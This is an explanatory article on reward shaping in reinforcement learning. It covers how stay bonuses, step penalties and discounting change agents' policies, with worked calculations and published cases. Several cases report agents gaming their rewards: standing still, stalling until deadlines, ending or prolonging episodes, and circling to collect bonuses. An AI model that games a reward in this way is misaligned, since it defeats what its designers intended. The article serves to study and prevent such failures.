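# Rewarding an agent for patience: how shaped step rewards work and how they go wrong

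## What does it mean to reward an agent for patience?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the current state (a description of the situation, such as where it is and where the cars are), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. The environment then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. An episode is one complete run of this cycle. It ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a goal or a crash.

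What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. The measure of a policy is its return: the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes. The optimal policy is the one with the highest return on average, since chance usually plays some part.

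Hahsler's programming tutorial, *MDP*, uses a grid of three rows and four columns with two terminal states, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move that doesn't reach a terminal state earns a reward of −0.04. The agent goes where it intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise veers off at a right angle. With γ = 1, a hand-written policy (go up, then right along the top row) earned about 0.70 on average over 1,000 simulated episodes, and the optimal policy about 0.74. A randomly generated policy wandered until the limit of 100 moves in every episode, for a return of −4 each time. The −0.04 is a step reward, which is a reward or penalty on a single move whatever its outcome, and here it discourages dawdling.

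### Task reward and shaping term

Step rewards can also encourage a way of behaving, and it then helps to distinguish the task reward from shaping terms. The task reward is the reward for what the designer wants achieved. A shaping term is an extra reward or penalty added to it to guide learning or behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the task reward as R and the shaping term as F. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer judges it on R alone. This raises the questions of whether a policy that is best under R + F is still best under R, and whether R + F is any easier to learn from than R alone.

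Designers use shaped rewards because agents learn slowly from many task rewards. Bahrpeyma's examples include a robot arm that earns nothing until it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place. Such a reward is sparse, and an agent that starts with random movements may go a very long time without earning it. A reward can also come so late that the agent has trouble connecting it with the action responsible, or be so coarse that a whole run gets a single score. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes shaping as the most straightforward remedy for sparse rewards, but warns that a naive shaping term can change the task, so that the best policy no longer does what the designer wanted.

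*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for large language models, notes that sparse rewards are simple to specify and allow solutions nobody foresaw, such as "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo. Sparse rewards are also harder to exploit, because each added term creates another opportunity for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward as written but does badly at what the designer intended.

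The other reason for shaping, which the same survey lists alongside faster learning, is to influence how the agent does the task. According to the survey, a shaping term can bias the agent toward desired behaviours, supposedly without altering the optimal policy very much. But a preference about how the task is done fits awkwardly into a scheme that judges the agent on R alone. Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to wait at kerbs. If waiting makes crossing safer and R includes a penalty for collisions, then R already favours waiting, and the shaping term only helps the robot learn this sooner. If the designer wants a calm robot for its own sake, even when the task takes longer, then a robot that complies will do slightly worse on R, and R was never a full statement of what the designer wanted. In that case the shaping term is meant to change the optimal policy. Designers do not always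 make clear which they intend, and the difference matters a good deal for potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Two meanings of patience

"Patience" is also ambiguous. In one sense it depends on the discount factor, γ, and people often call an agent with γ near 1 patient or far-sighted. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, and a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37%. At γ = 0.9, those weights are about 35% and almost zero.

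*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor γ as part of a person's preferences, an intrinsic willingness to trade present consumption for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, discounting also keeps the return finite when a task has no end and makes the standard updates converge on a single answer. Engineers therefore often treat γ as a tuning parameter, so a value of 0.99 in a training script doesn't necessarily reflect a preference about time.

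In the other sense, an agent is patient when it waits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast the reward grows as well as on γ. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives one rule for problems of this kind across biology, economics and machine learning. The value of a reward collected later is its size at that time multiplied by a discount. Waiting raises this value as long as the reward grows faster than the discount shrinks it, and the time to act is when the two rates become equal. For an agent that moves in steps, waiting one more step is worthwhile if the reward grows by a factor of more than 1/γ. At γ = 0.99 the reward has to grow by more than about 1% per step, and at γ = 0.5 it has to more than double.

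In one of their worked cases, the reward grows in proportion to time and the discount rate is 0.05, so it is best to collect at time 20. With the same discount rate, an agent that could first collect at time 5 should wait 15 units of time, while an agent whose first opportunity comes at time 25 should collect at once.

A high discount factor, then, doesn't necessarily make an agent wait. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is next to a prize of 10 that will never grow. Waiting one step reduces the prize's discounted value to 9.9, so the optimal policy takes it immediately.

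A short-sighted agent can also choose to wait. If a prize is worth 1 now and 3 on the next step, an agent with γ = 0.5 values waiting at 1.5, so it should wait. An agent with γ = 0 is not patient in any useful sense, because it values only the next reward, but it will stand still for ever if standing still earns a little and every other action earns nothing.

Penalties make the separation even clearer, because a low discount factor can itself cause the agent to wait. To an agent with γ = 0.5, an unavoidable penalty of 10 counts as 10 now but only 1.25 if it comes three steps later, so the agent puts it off. Tannira and Bettencourt work out a case in which the loss grows at an ever faster rate, and the best delay is proportional to the discount rate, so an agent that discounts more steeply waits longer. If the loss always grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, the agent postpones it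 forever, which they compare to runaway debt.

The two senses are still related. According to *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, a theoretical paper on when to stop a process and collect the payoff, a decision-maker who is more patient in the discounting sense stops later in virtually any such problem, though the paper gives an example in which greater patience leads to stopping earlier. A higher γ will therefore often lengthen a worthwhile wait, but it is a poor way to make an agent wait in particular situations. An observer also can't infer γ from an agent's behaviour, because slower growth of the reward has the same effect on the decision as steeper discounting.

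For an agent at the edge of a road, the relevant sense of patience is behavioural. The agent is patient if it waits when, and only when, waiting improves the outcome. It shows patience by letting a lorry pass before crossing, but not by standing at an empty road. *Why did the human cross the Road?*, a preliminary study of simulated pedestrians on a two-way street, reports that a very simple reward function was enough to produce pedestrians who used crossings or waited for cars to pass.

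### The road-crossing game

Rewarding each direction of movement separately is common in games of this type. The teaching model *Frogger*, based on the arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road, has adjustable rewards for moving left, right, up and down, as well as for winning and dying. A closer precedent is *Crossy Road AI* (Janssens, 2023), a Leiden University bachelor thesis that uses a home-made version of a game in which a chicken crosses an endless series of roads, rivers and railways. The agent received 10 for reaching a new row and −100 for a move that ended the episode. It also received −100 for trying to walk into an obstacle such as a bush, although this merely left it where it was. Any other move earned a step reward: 2 for up, 0 for standing still, −1 for left or right, and −4 for down. Janssens penalised sideways moves so that an agent with no clear path ahead would stand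 still instead of shuffling left and right. An earlier student thesis on Frogger, which Janssens cites, had found its agent too hasty on the floating logs and suggested that not penalising inaction might help.

Janssens compared agents with and without step rewards at four sizes of visual field, testing each agent for 1,000 episodes. With step rewards, the median number of rows reached rose for three of the sizes (from 145 to 165.5 for the best agent) and fell from 95 to 85 for the smallest. Scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages. Because the step rewards also rewarded forward movement, as well as penalizing sideways movement more than waiting, the comparison cannot show how much, if anything, patience contributed.

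A smaller game makes the effect of each number easier to follow. An agent starts in row 7 and has to reach row 0, seven moves up. Row 7 has no cars, but cars pass along the rows between it and the goal. On every step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. An episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or crashes. The discount factor is 0.99 by default, which Janssens also used.

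| Event or action | Reward | Part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching row 0 | +10, and the episode ends | task reward |
| Crash | −10, and the episode ends | task reward |
| Up | 0 | none |
| Stay | +0.1 | shaping term (the stay bonus) |
| Left or right | −0.1 | shaping term |
| Down | −0.2 | shaping term |

The two parts add up, so a sideways step into a car earns −10.1.

The +10 makes crossing the purpose of the game. The −10 penalizes a crash as much as the +10 rewards a crossing, and it gives the agent a reason to let a car go by even without shaping. With only these two rewards, the reward signal is sparse. An agent that picks its actions at random will begin with seven ups in a row about once in 78,000 attempts. Slower routes also lead to the goal, but each extra step among the cars is another chance of a crash.

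The step rewards do little about that, because they shape how the agent moves and none of them rewards progress. The designer sets the reward for moving up to 0 to avoid pushing the agent into traffic, and relies on the goal reward to draw it forward. The stay bonus should make waiting for a gap slightly more attractive than moving needlessly. The penalty of 0.1 for a sideways step should stop aimless shuffling but is small enough to allow a detour around an obstacle. Moving down carries twice that penalty because it undoes progress, but 0.2 is still tiny compared with the penalty for a crash, so an agent in the path of a car should still step back.

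None of these step rewards depends on the traffic, however. Staying earns +0.1 whether the agent is in front of a lorry or beside an empty road, and whether it is the first step of an episode or the five-hundredth. The bonus therefore rewards staying still, and the designer relies on its small size to produce patience. A single bonus is a hundredth of the goal reward, so it should change the agent's choice only when little else is at stake. This holds for one step, but the agent can collect the bonus again on every step it stays.

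## How large must a step reward be to change what the agent does?

An agent that can collect the stay bonus on every step is choosing between the goal and the combined value of many bonuses. A designer can often calculate exactly how large each bonus must be for staying to be worth more than reaching the goal. Movement penalties have similar break-even points.

### The 4×3 grid

The grid in Hahsler's tutorial comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and is the standard classroom example. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The +1 exit is in the top right corner, and the −1 exit is directly below it. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. A move into the wall or the edge leaves the agent where it was. As before, one move in five slips at a right angle to the intended direction, and rewards are not discounted.

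Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, gives the best policy for five settings of the step reward.

| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round to keep away from the −1, but accept a little risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of the −1, however long that takes |
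| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Different policies are best between these ranges. Solving the grid exactly puts the two lowest limits at −1.6497 and −0.4526, slightly below the figures usually given, but the policies are the same.

When the penalty for each step is very large, the agent does best to finish as soon as possible. The good exit is worth 2 more than the bad one, so a detour to reach it lowers the total reward if the penalties for the extra steps add up to more than 2. In the University of Waterloo's *Markov Decision Process*, a set of lecture notes on the same grid, an agent next to the −1 exit walks straight into it.

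A small change to the step reward of −0.04 can change what the agent does. From the third square of the bottom row, the short cut to the +1 goes up past the bad exit and takes three moves, while the long way goes back through the starting corner and takes seven. Hahsler solved the grid exactly and found that the long way is worth 0.651 from this square and the short cut 0.633. Counting slips, the long way averages 8.4 moves and ends in the bad exit about 2.6% of the time, while the short cut averages about 4.5 moves and ends there about 11.3% of the time. The long way therefore takes 3.9 more moves but lowers the risk of the bad exit by nearly 9 percentage points. Because the two exits' rewards differ by 2, that reduction is worth 0.175. The long way is better only if the penalty per move is less than about 0.045, so a step reward of −0.05 would make the agent take the short cut.

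The same arithmetic explains why the best policy stays the same over a range of step rewards and then changes abruptly. *Making Complex Decisions*, from aimacode, the project that publishes code and problems for the textbook, includes an exercise on finding every threshold in the grid. According to the hint, the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward. Each policy's value therefore forms a straight line, whose slope is the average number of steps the policy takes. The best policy at a given step reward has the highest line there, so the agent's behaviour changes only where another line crosses above it.

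When the step reward is between −0.0221 and 0, the penalty per step is so small that the agent in effect waits. Beside the bad exit, it repeatedly walks into the wall on the opposite side until it slips up or down. This takes five moves on average, and none of them can land it in the −1. In the corner below the bad exit, it pushes against the bottom edge until it slips left, which takes ten moves on average. The agent waits without any bonus for standing still because waiting removes the risk of entering the bad exit.

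Without discounting, the size of a positive step reward doesn't matter. Even with a reward of only a millionth per step, an agent that never leaves collects an unlimited total, which is more than it could get by exiting.

Discounting makes that total finite, but it also penalizes delay, separately from the step reward. The textbook project's code notebook, aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, solves the grid with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent takes the short cut under the computed policy, which is the same for step rewards of −0.04 and −0.4, although the accompanying text still describes the long way round. So a threshold calculated at one discount factor can't be assumed to hold at another.

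### The stay bonus on an empty road

In the road-crossing game, an empty road is the simplest place to look for the flip, because waiting there cannot improve anything and a patient agent would cross at once. Seven moves up earn nothing for the first six and +10 on the last, so crossing is worth

0.99⁶ × 10 = 9.41.

An agent that never leaves row 7 earns 0.1 on every step for ever, which is worth

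0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

The best policy in the game as designed is therefore never to cross. The designer set the bonus at a hundredth of the goal reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving that bonus at every step forever is worth exactly a hundred bonuses, which equals the goal reward.

The two policies tie at a stay bonus of about 0.094. At 0.09, staying for ever is worth 9 and the agent crosses immediately. It never compromises by pausing for a while and then crossing, since the value of waiting k steps first is

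(1 − 0.99ᵏ) × (value of staying for ever) + 0.99ᵏ × (value of crossing).

This is a weighted average of the two extremes, so it can't beat the better of them. On an empty road, no size of bonus produces a short wait. The bonus either changes nothing or stops the agent altogether, and trained agents have behaved this way in practice. Because the change at 0.094 is so sharp, that number is also useful for testing.

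Looking one step ahead gives the same answer. Delaying a crossing worth 9.41 by one step reduces its value by 1%, or 0.094. If the bonus for waiting is larger than that, the agent gains by waiting, and since the road is unchanged at the next step, it gains by waiting again. The loss from waiting is slightly larger closer to the goal. In row 1, a single move earns the full 10, so waiting one step loses 0.1, and the game's bonus of 0.1 leaves the agent exactly indifferent.

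The smallest bonus that makes the agent wait forever depends heavily on the discount factor. With the same goal reward, it is 0.53 when γ is 0.9 and just under 0.01 when γ is 0.999. An agent that is more patient in the discounting sense needs a smaller bonus to stand still forever because it counts more of the future bonuses. The risk of a crash also lowers the threshold. If even the best available crossing ends in a crash one time in twenty, crossing is worth about 8.5 and the agent stops setting out at a bonus of about 0.085.

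A bonus safely below the flip makes the agent slightly more patient, as the designer intended. With no bonus, a one-step wait in row 7 reduces the agent's return by 0.094, and a crash reduces it by 19.4 (the 9.41 that the agent would have earned, plus the penalty of 10). Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about half a percentage point. A bonus of 0.05 roughly halves the loss from waiting, which lowers that threshold to about a quarter of a point. The bonus is hardly needed, because the agent already waits for a half-point improvement in safety without it.

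### Step limits and clocks

Designers usually cap the length of a training episode, which changes the calculation. According to the University of Waterloo notes, the best action in a given square then depends on how much time is left. An agent with three days left has to head aggressively for the exit, while one with a hundred has time for the longer route.

Suppose the road-crossing game stops after 200 steps, there is no discounting, and the agent can see a clock. Crossing at once earns 10, and staying put for the whole episode earns 20, or 0.1 per step. The best plan is to wait for 193 steps, collecting 19.3, and then cross in the last seven for another 10, a total of 29.3. Any positive bonus, however small, makes this plan the best one, because the agent can wait until step 193 and still earn the full reward for crossing. On a busy road the agent would leave somewhat earlier to allow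 for cars but still spend most of the episode at the kerb.

Without the clock, the agent can't time its departure. If it always takes the same action in the same situation, then once it chooses to stay, it will stay for all 200 steps.

| Discount factor | Step limit | Clock | Crossing at once | Best plan with a stay bonus of 0.1 | Bonus above which the agent delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | none | 9.41 | never cross: 10 | 0.094 |
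| 0.99 | 200 | visible | 9.41 | wait 193 steps, then cross: 9.92 | 0.094 |
| none | 200 | visible | 10 | wait 193 steps, then cross: 29.3 | 0 |
| none | 200 | hidden | 10 | never cross: 20 | 0.05 |

An agent that waits 193 steps before crossing an empty road still reaches the goal every time, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would not notice the problem.

### The price a sideways penalty puts on risk

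The penalties in the game work differently from the bonus, because no agent collects them on purpose. Their effect is to set how much danger the agent accepts to avoid paying. Suppose the square ahead might contain a car by the time the agent gets there, while a step to the side leads to a clear column. The sidestep costs the penalty plus one step of delay, and moving up risks the loss from a crash. Leaving the stay bonus aside, the agent should sidestep if doing so reduces the chance of a crash by more than

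(penalty + cost of one step's delay) / (loss from a crash).

With the game's penalty of 0.1, this ratio is (0.1 + 0.094) / 19.4, or 1.0%. The agent dodges whenever the chance of being run over is greater than one in a hundred, which seems reasonable. If the designer raises the penalty to 2 to discourage shuffling, the ratio becomes 2.094 / 19.4, or 10.8%. The agent now accepts a one-in-ten chance of being run over, because dodging would lower its expected return more than the risk does. The crash penalty is still 10, and a designer who checked only that this was much larger than 2 might think the agent was as careful as before.

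A penalty for moving down works the same way, except that an agent that retreats also has to cross the row again. With the game's penalty of 0.2 and two steps of delay, an agent in the middle of the road will retreat if doing so lowers its risk by about 2%.

Large penalties can also add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. At a penalty of 2 per sidestep, a route that needs five sidesteps has a negative value even if it is perfectly safe. The agent would then do better never to leave row 7, even without a stay bonus.

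### Quantum Frog

The same calculation applies to a published game that closely resembles the running example. *Quantum Frog* (Mankarious, 2026) trains agents on an 8×8 board where a frog starts in row 7 and has to reach row 0. Cars drive along rows 1 to 6, wrapping round at the edges, and move only when a frog acts. The frog has the same five actions as the agent in the running example, and it sees the position and speed of every car, so the traffic is perfectly predictable.

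Reaching the goal earns +100 and hitting a car earns −100. A move up earns +1, and any other action, including waiting, earns −1. These rewards, divided by ten, are nearly the same as in the running example, except that moving up earns a little and staying is penalized instead of rewarded. The discount factor is again 0.99, and a game stops after 200 steps.

The main single-frog agent used a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Mankarious trained it with four cars, in four runs of 150,000 steps, and then tested it with one to six cars for 200 games each. It learned to rush, moving straight up at almost every step. It won 95.2% of its games with one car, 69.0% with four and 58.8% with six. Games lasted an average of 7.0 steps with one car, 6.3 with four and 6.0 with six. The last two averages are below the seven steps a crossing needs because they include games that ended early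 in a crash.

Mankarious also trained pairs of frogs, both of which had to get across. When each frog learned separately from its own reward, both got across in only 43.0% of games even with one car, and the games averaged about 90 steps. When the two frogs shared their combined reward, joint success with one car rose to 75.0% and games shortened to about six steps. Both frogs rushed at the same time, rather than one holding back while the other went ahead.

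According to Mankarious, rushing is optimal in this game, and the step cost of 1 makes it dominant. On this account, every extra step adds to the cost and gives the cars another chance to hit the frog. Mankarious suggests that lowering the step cost to 0.1 might encourage more dodging, and that raising it to 5 would make anything but a straight run uncompetitive.

The rewards favor waiting if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about one percentage point. A crossing without a crash earns 100 after discounting. Waiting one step lowers the return by about 2, with 1 from the step penalty and 1 from delaying the crossing, while crashing instead of crossing lowers it by 200. With four cars, the rushing agent was losing 31% of its games. If waiting could make the crossing safe, waiting up to about 35 steps would still increase the agent's return.

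The start row has no cars, so the frog can wait there safely for as long as it likes. The argument about exposure applies once it is standing among the cars. Because the traffic is predictable, the frog can also choose when to cross. On a board eight squares wide, a car that moves one square at a time is back where it started after eight steps. If the wrap is exact and the game checks for collisions once per step, each such car blocks a straight run up the frog's column at only one of eight possible departure times. Four of these cars leave at least four departure times clear, so the frog never has to wait more than four steps, which would lose it just under 8 in total. Cars that move two squares at a time can block two departure times each, so the frog might also need to sidestep them.

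The agents may have rushed, then, because they had not learned to use the traffic information. A comparison with frogs that ignore the cars gives some support to this. If the cars start in random columns, a frog that walks straight up meets any particular car one time in eight. If two frogs rush side by side in different columns, one of them meets it two times in eight.

| Cars | One frog ignoring traffic | One frog trained by Mankarious | Two frogs ignoring traffic | Two frogs trained together by Mankarious |
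|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 84.6% | 56.3% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 79.8% | 42.2% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 69.0% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 60.8% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| 6 | 44.9% | 58.8% | 17.8% | 17.0% |

The trained pairs did about as well as frogs that ignored the cars. The single frog did 8 to 14 points better, so it must have dodged or timed its moves occasionally, but it still lost many games it should have won by waiting briefly. An earlier single-frog agent, which stored a separate value for every position it had seen instead of using a network, won 58.5% of its games with four cars, almost exactly the rate for a frog that ignores them.

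These calculations rest on assumptions about how the cars start and wrap. Mankarious did not vary the step cost, so no experiment in the paper tests whether it causes the rushing. By the same method, waiting at a step cost of 0.1 would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing by at least about half a percentage point, and at a step cost of 5 it would need to reduce the risk by 3 points. Both reductions are small compared with a 31% chance of losing. If the calculations are right, agents trained at 0.1 might well keep rushing, and a good planner would still wait at 5.

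Retraining the agents over a range of step costs would test the claim directly. Exact planning would show what the best policy is with less computation. For any one set of cars, the frog can be on 64 squares and the traffic, with an exact wrap, can be in at most eight arrangements, so there are at most 512 situations. Value iteration, the method Hahsler used on the 4×3 grid, recalculates the value of each situation from the ones that can follow it until the values settle. It needed 58 passes there, and an ordinary laptop could still solve a board of 512 situations almost at once.

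## What have agents done when stillness or movement was priced wrongly?

Exact planning finds the best policy for a given set of rewards, but most agents learn by trial and error and may learn a worse one. If an agent stands still because the rewards make that the best policy, the designer has to change the rewards. If it could have earned more by doing the task but never learned how, changing the training may be enough. Both kinds of failure have occurred in practice, although the only evidence for many cases is a designer's remark.

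### Standing still

In 2018, 425 teams entered a contest to make a simulated human with an artificial leg walk. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe the task and the leading entries. The agent controlled 19 muscles, and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, unless the figure fell over. In the final round, the figure had to follow a requested speed and direction that changed about three times per episode. Each step earned

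10 − (error in velocity)² − a small charge for muscle effort.

The requested speed was 1.25 m/s at the start, and the reward for each step was 10 minus the squared error in speed. A figure standing still therefore earned 10 − 1.25², or about 8.44, on every step, while a perfect walker earned 10. In the first round, the requested speed was fixed at 3 m/s and the reward was 9 minus the squared error, so standing still earned 0.

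Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, reported that the final-round reward produced agents that were "satisfied with standing still". A figure that stood still for a whole episode with a target speed of 1.25 m/s would score about 8,440 out of a possible 10,000, while the winning team scored 9,981. But walking is harder to learn than standing, and a fall ends the episode. Without discounting, a perfect walker has to stay upright for 844 of the 1,000 steps to earn as much as a figure that never moves. At a discount factor of 0.99, it needs about 185 steps, or just under two seconds, which is still a long time for a beginner that falls on its first stride. Early attempts at walking therefore lower the return, and training pushes the agent back towards standing. Standing still is a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy makes it worse, although a large change would make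 it better.

Several competitors changed the reward they trained on. The table gives the resulting reward per step at 1.25 m/s, leaving aside muscle effort.

| Reward used in training | Standing still | Walking perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.44 | 10 |
| Ljungström: velocity penalty multiplied by 8, up to a maximum of 12 | −2 | 10 |
| Aditya Bhatt: 10 / (1 + squared error) | 3.90 | 10 |
| Jeremy Watson: 2 in place of the base reward of 10 | 0.44 | 2 |

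After Ljungström's change, standing still no longer earned a positive reward at the opening speed, but it did when the requested speed was below about 1.12 m/s. Watson, whose agent had also learned to stand still, wrote that the smaller base reward made standing still earn a negative amount, but by Watson's formula that happens only above 1.41 m/s. The change helped anyway, because standing still now earned 22% of the full reward instead of 84%. Sergey Kolesnikov's team, which came third, made a smaller version of the same change, but did so because an always-positive reward had slowed learning.

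None of these competitors tested the change to the reward separately from their other changes, so their accounts of its effect are untested. Lance Rane, who finished seventh, did run a controlled comparison. Rane's agents normally began each episode in a posture taken at random from a recording of a person walking. When Rane removed these starting postures and kept the reward the same, the agents still scored fairly well, but by staying still. The result is an average over three runs. It fits the explanation that standing still is a local optimum, because an agent that begins in mid-stride can discover the reward for walking without first learning to take a step.

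The problem came back in the next year's contest. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (Akimov, 2019) describes the third-place entry. Early in training the agents "refused to move", so Akimov added a bonus for body speed. Even with the bonus, one agent, which estimated the value of the total reward, spent its first 30 hours of training learning to stand with little effort and tap the ground with its right foot. Another agent, trained on the same rewards but with a separate value estimate for each part, moved from the beginning and scored about 160, compared with 140 for the first. Akimov shows only one training curve for each agent, so some of the difference could be luck.

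### Waiting until the last moment

A robot can also delay moving without a bonus for standing still. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in simulation to reach a target one to five metres away. Each episode lasted six seconds, and the robot's distance from the target counted only during the last second, so it could choose its own path and pace until then. Throughout the episode it was penalised for joint torques, collisions, abrupt changes of action, and acceleration of the joints and feet. These penalties were larger when it walked than when it stood. The robot also received the remaining time as an input.

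According to Rudin and colleagues, the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. Discounting caused this by giving the agent a reason to put off unavoidable penalties. Arriving early earns no more than arriving just in time, so the timing of the walk affects only the penalties, and each step of delay multiplies their total by the discount factor γ. The robot therefore does best to wait until it has just enough time left to reach the target. If it acts 50 times a second and γ is 0.99, waiting three seconds reduces the discounted penalties to 22% of what they would have been without the wait.

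This calculation takes the pace as given, but the robot also has to weigh a small penalty for walking now against a larger one for running later. A simple model shows how discounting affects this choice. Suppose the penalty at each step is the square of the robot's speed. Without discounting, the total penalty is smallest if the robot walks at a constant speed for the whole five seconds. With discounting, the best plan is to speed up by a factor of 1/γ at every step. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, the robot is moving about 12 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. If moving also carries a fixed penalty per step, whatever the speed, the best plan can begin with standing still.

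A discount factor closer to 1 would weaken the incentive to delay, but the training algorithm needs a value below 1 for stability, and any such value leaves some incentive. Rudin and colleagues instead added a stalling penalty of −1 whenever the robot was moving slower than 0.1 m/s and was more than 0.5 metres from the target. The distance condition lets the robot stand still once it has arrived. A robot that creeps along at just over 0.1 m/s also avoids the penalty, and could cover about half a metre in the first five seconds before starting to run. Rudin and colleagues do not report such creeping. They also do not compare robots trained with and without the penalty, so their account of the waiting and its cure is the designers' observation rather than a tested result.

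If the period in which distance counted was too short, the policy also learned to jump or lean towards the target just before the episode ended. The simulation then reset the robot, but a real robot would have crashed. Counting distance for a full second forced the policy to come to a stable stop.

Rudin and colleagues compared rewarding the robot only at the end with two other designs, a reward for following a commanded speed and a reward for being close to the target at every step. The table gives the hardest version of each terrain that the robots crossed at least 95% of the time in simulation.

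| Terrain | Commanded speed | Closeness at every step | Closeness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | not solved | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

A robot rewarded for keeping to a commanded speed loses reward if it slows down before a jump or stops somewhere dangerous. If it is instead rewarded at every step for being close to its target, it earns the most by getting there as fast as possible. Rudin and colleagues never ran a policy trained this way on a real robot, because its aggressive movements might have damaged the machine. A reward given only at the end allows more patience than either of the other rewards, because the robot can take its time over a difficult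 obstacle.

The test favored the commanded-speed robot because it counted a crossing as a success even if the robot fell afterwards. But the team did not further tune the per-step reward for closeness. Rewarding only the end also made training less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail.

### Ending early or refusing to end

Designers also make ending an episode more or less attractive, often without noticing, because an agent earns nothing after a terminal state. As on the 4×3 grid, an agent that loses enough by continuing will take even a bad exit, and one that gains from every step has a reason to avoid all exits.

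Penalizing an agent for standing still can give it an incentive to end the episode early. Under Ljungström's reward, a figure that stands still when the target speed is 1.25 m/s loses 2 on every step, and falling over stops the losses, so an agent that can stand but not walk would do better to fall at once. Ljungström does not report an agent that fell deliberately, and the final agent walked well, but the incentive exists until the agent has learned to walk.

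*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found the same bias in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, step rewards come from a network called the discriminator instead of being set by hand. The discriminator learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns more when its moves look like the expert's. If D is the probability the discriminator gives to a move being the expert's, some versions use −log(1 − D) as the reward, which is never negative and so gives the agent a reason to keep going, while others use log D, which is never positive and so gives it a reason to stop early. Both biases are present whatever the expert did.

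One worked example has a start, a middle and a goal, and the expert moves through them in that order. With a reward that is never negative and a fully trained discriminator, the expert's first move earns about 0.30 and the second 0.48. Moving back from the middle to the start earns about 0, because the expert never does it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77. An agent that goes back once and then repeats the route earns 1.06, and one that moves between the start and the middle forever earns about 15. The expert's route is the best policy only if the discount factor is below about 0.73. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a later paper on the same problem, calls this incentive to prolong the episode survival bias.

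Kostrikov and colleagues also trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a discriminator that had learned nothing. It returned 0.5 for every move, so each step earned the same positive reward. The agent scored around 1,000 per episode, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. A constant reward contains no information about hopping, so it can only have encouraged the agent to avoid falls. That was enough for a respectable score because the task includes a bonus for staying up.

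The same formula failed on tasks that called for speed, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent failed completely to match the human demonstrators. Kostrikov and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, under a formula that allows both positive and negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's moves from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learned to end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

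They treat the time after an episode as a state the agent never leaves, and learn a reward for that state too. If the expert finishes the task, being finished also looks like expert behaviour and earns a reward. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly from the human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) says the change removes the bias in both directions but requires extra terminal states in the environment.

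The same idea works for a hand-written reward. In the road-crossing game, the agent stops receiving the stay bonus of 0.1 per step when it reaches the goal. If the bonus continued after that, crossing at once would be worth 18.7 and staying forever would still be worth 10, so the agent would cross.

### Collecting the bonus instead of doing the task

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known example of an agent that pursued its bonus at the expense of its task. The agent was trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest of each circle.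 Such a loop is a positive cycle, a sequence of moves that returns to its start and earns net shaping reward each time round.

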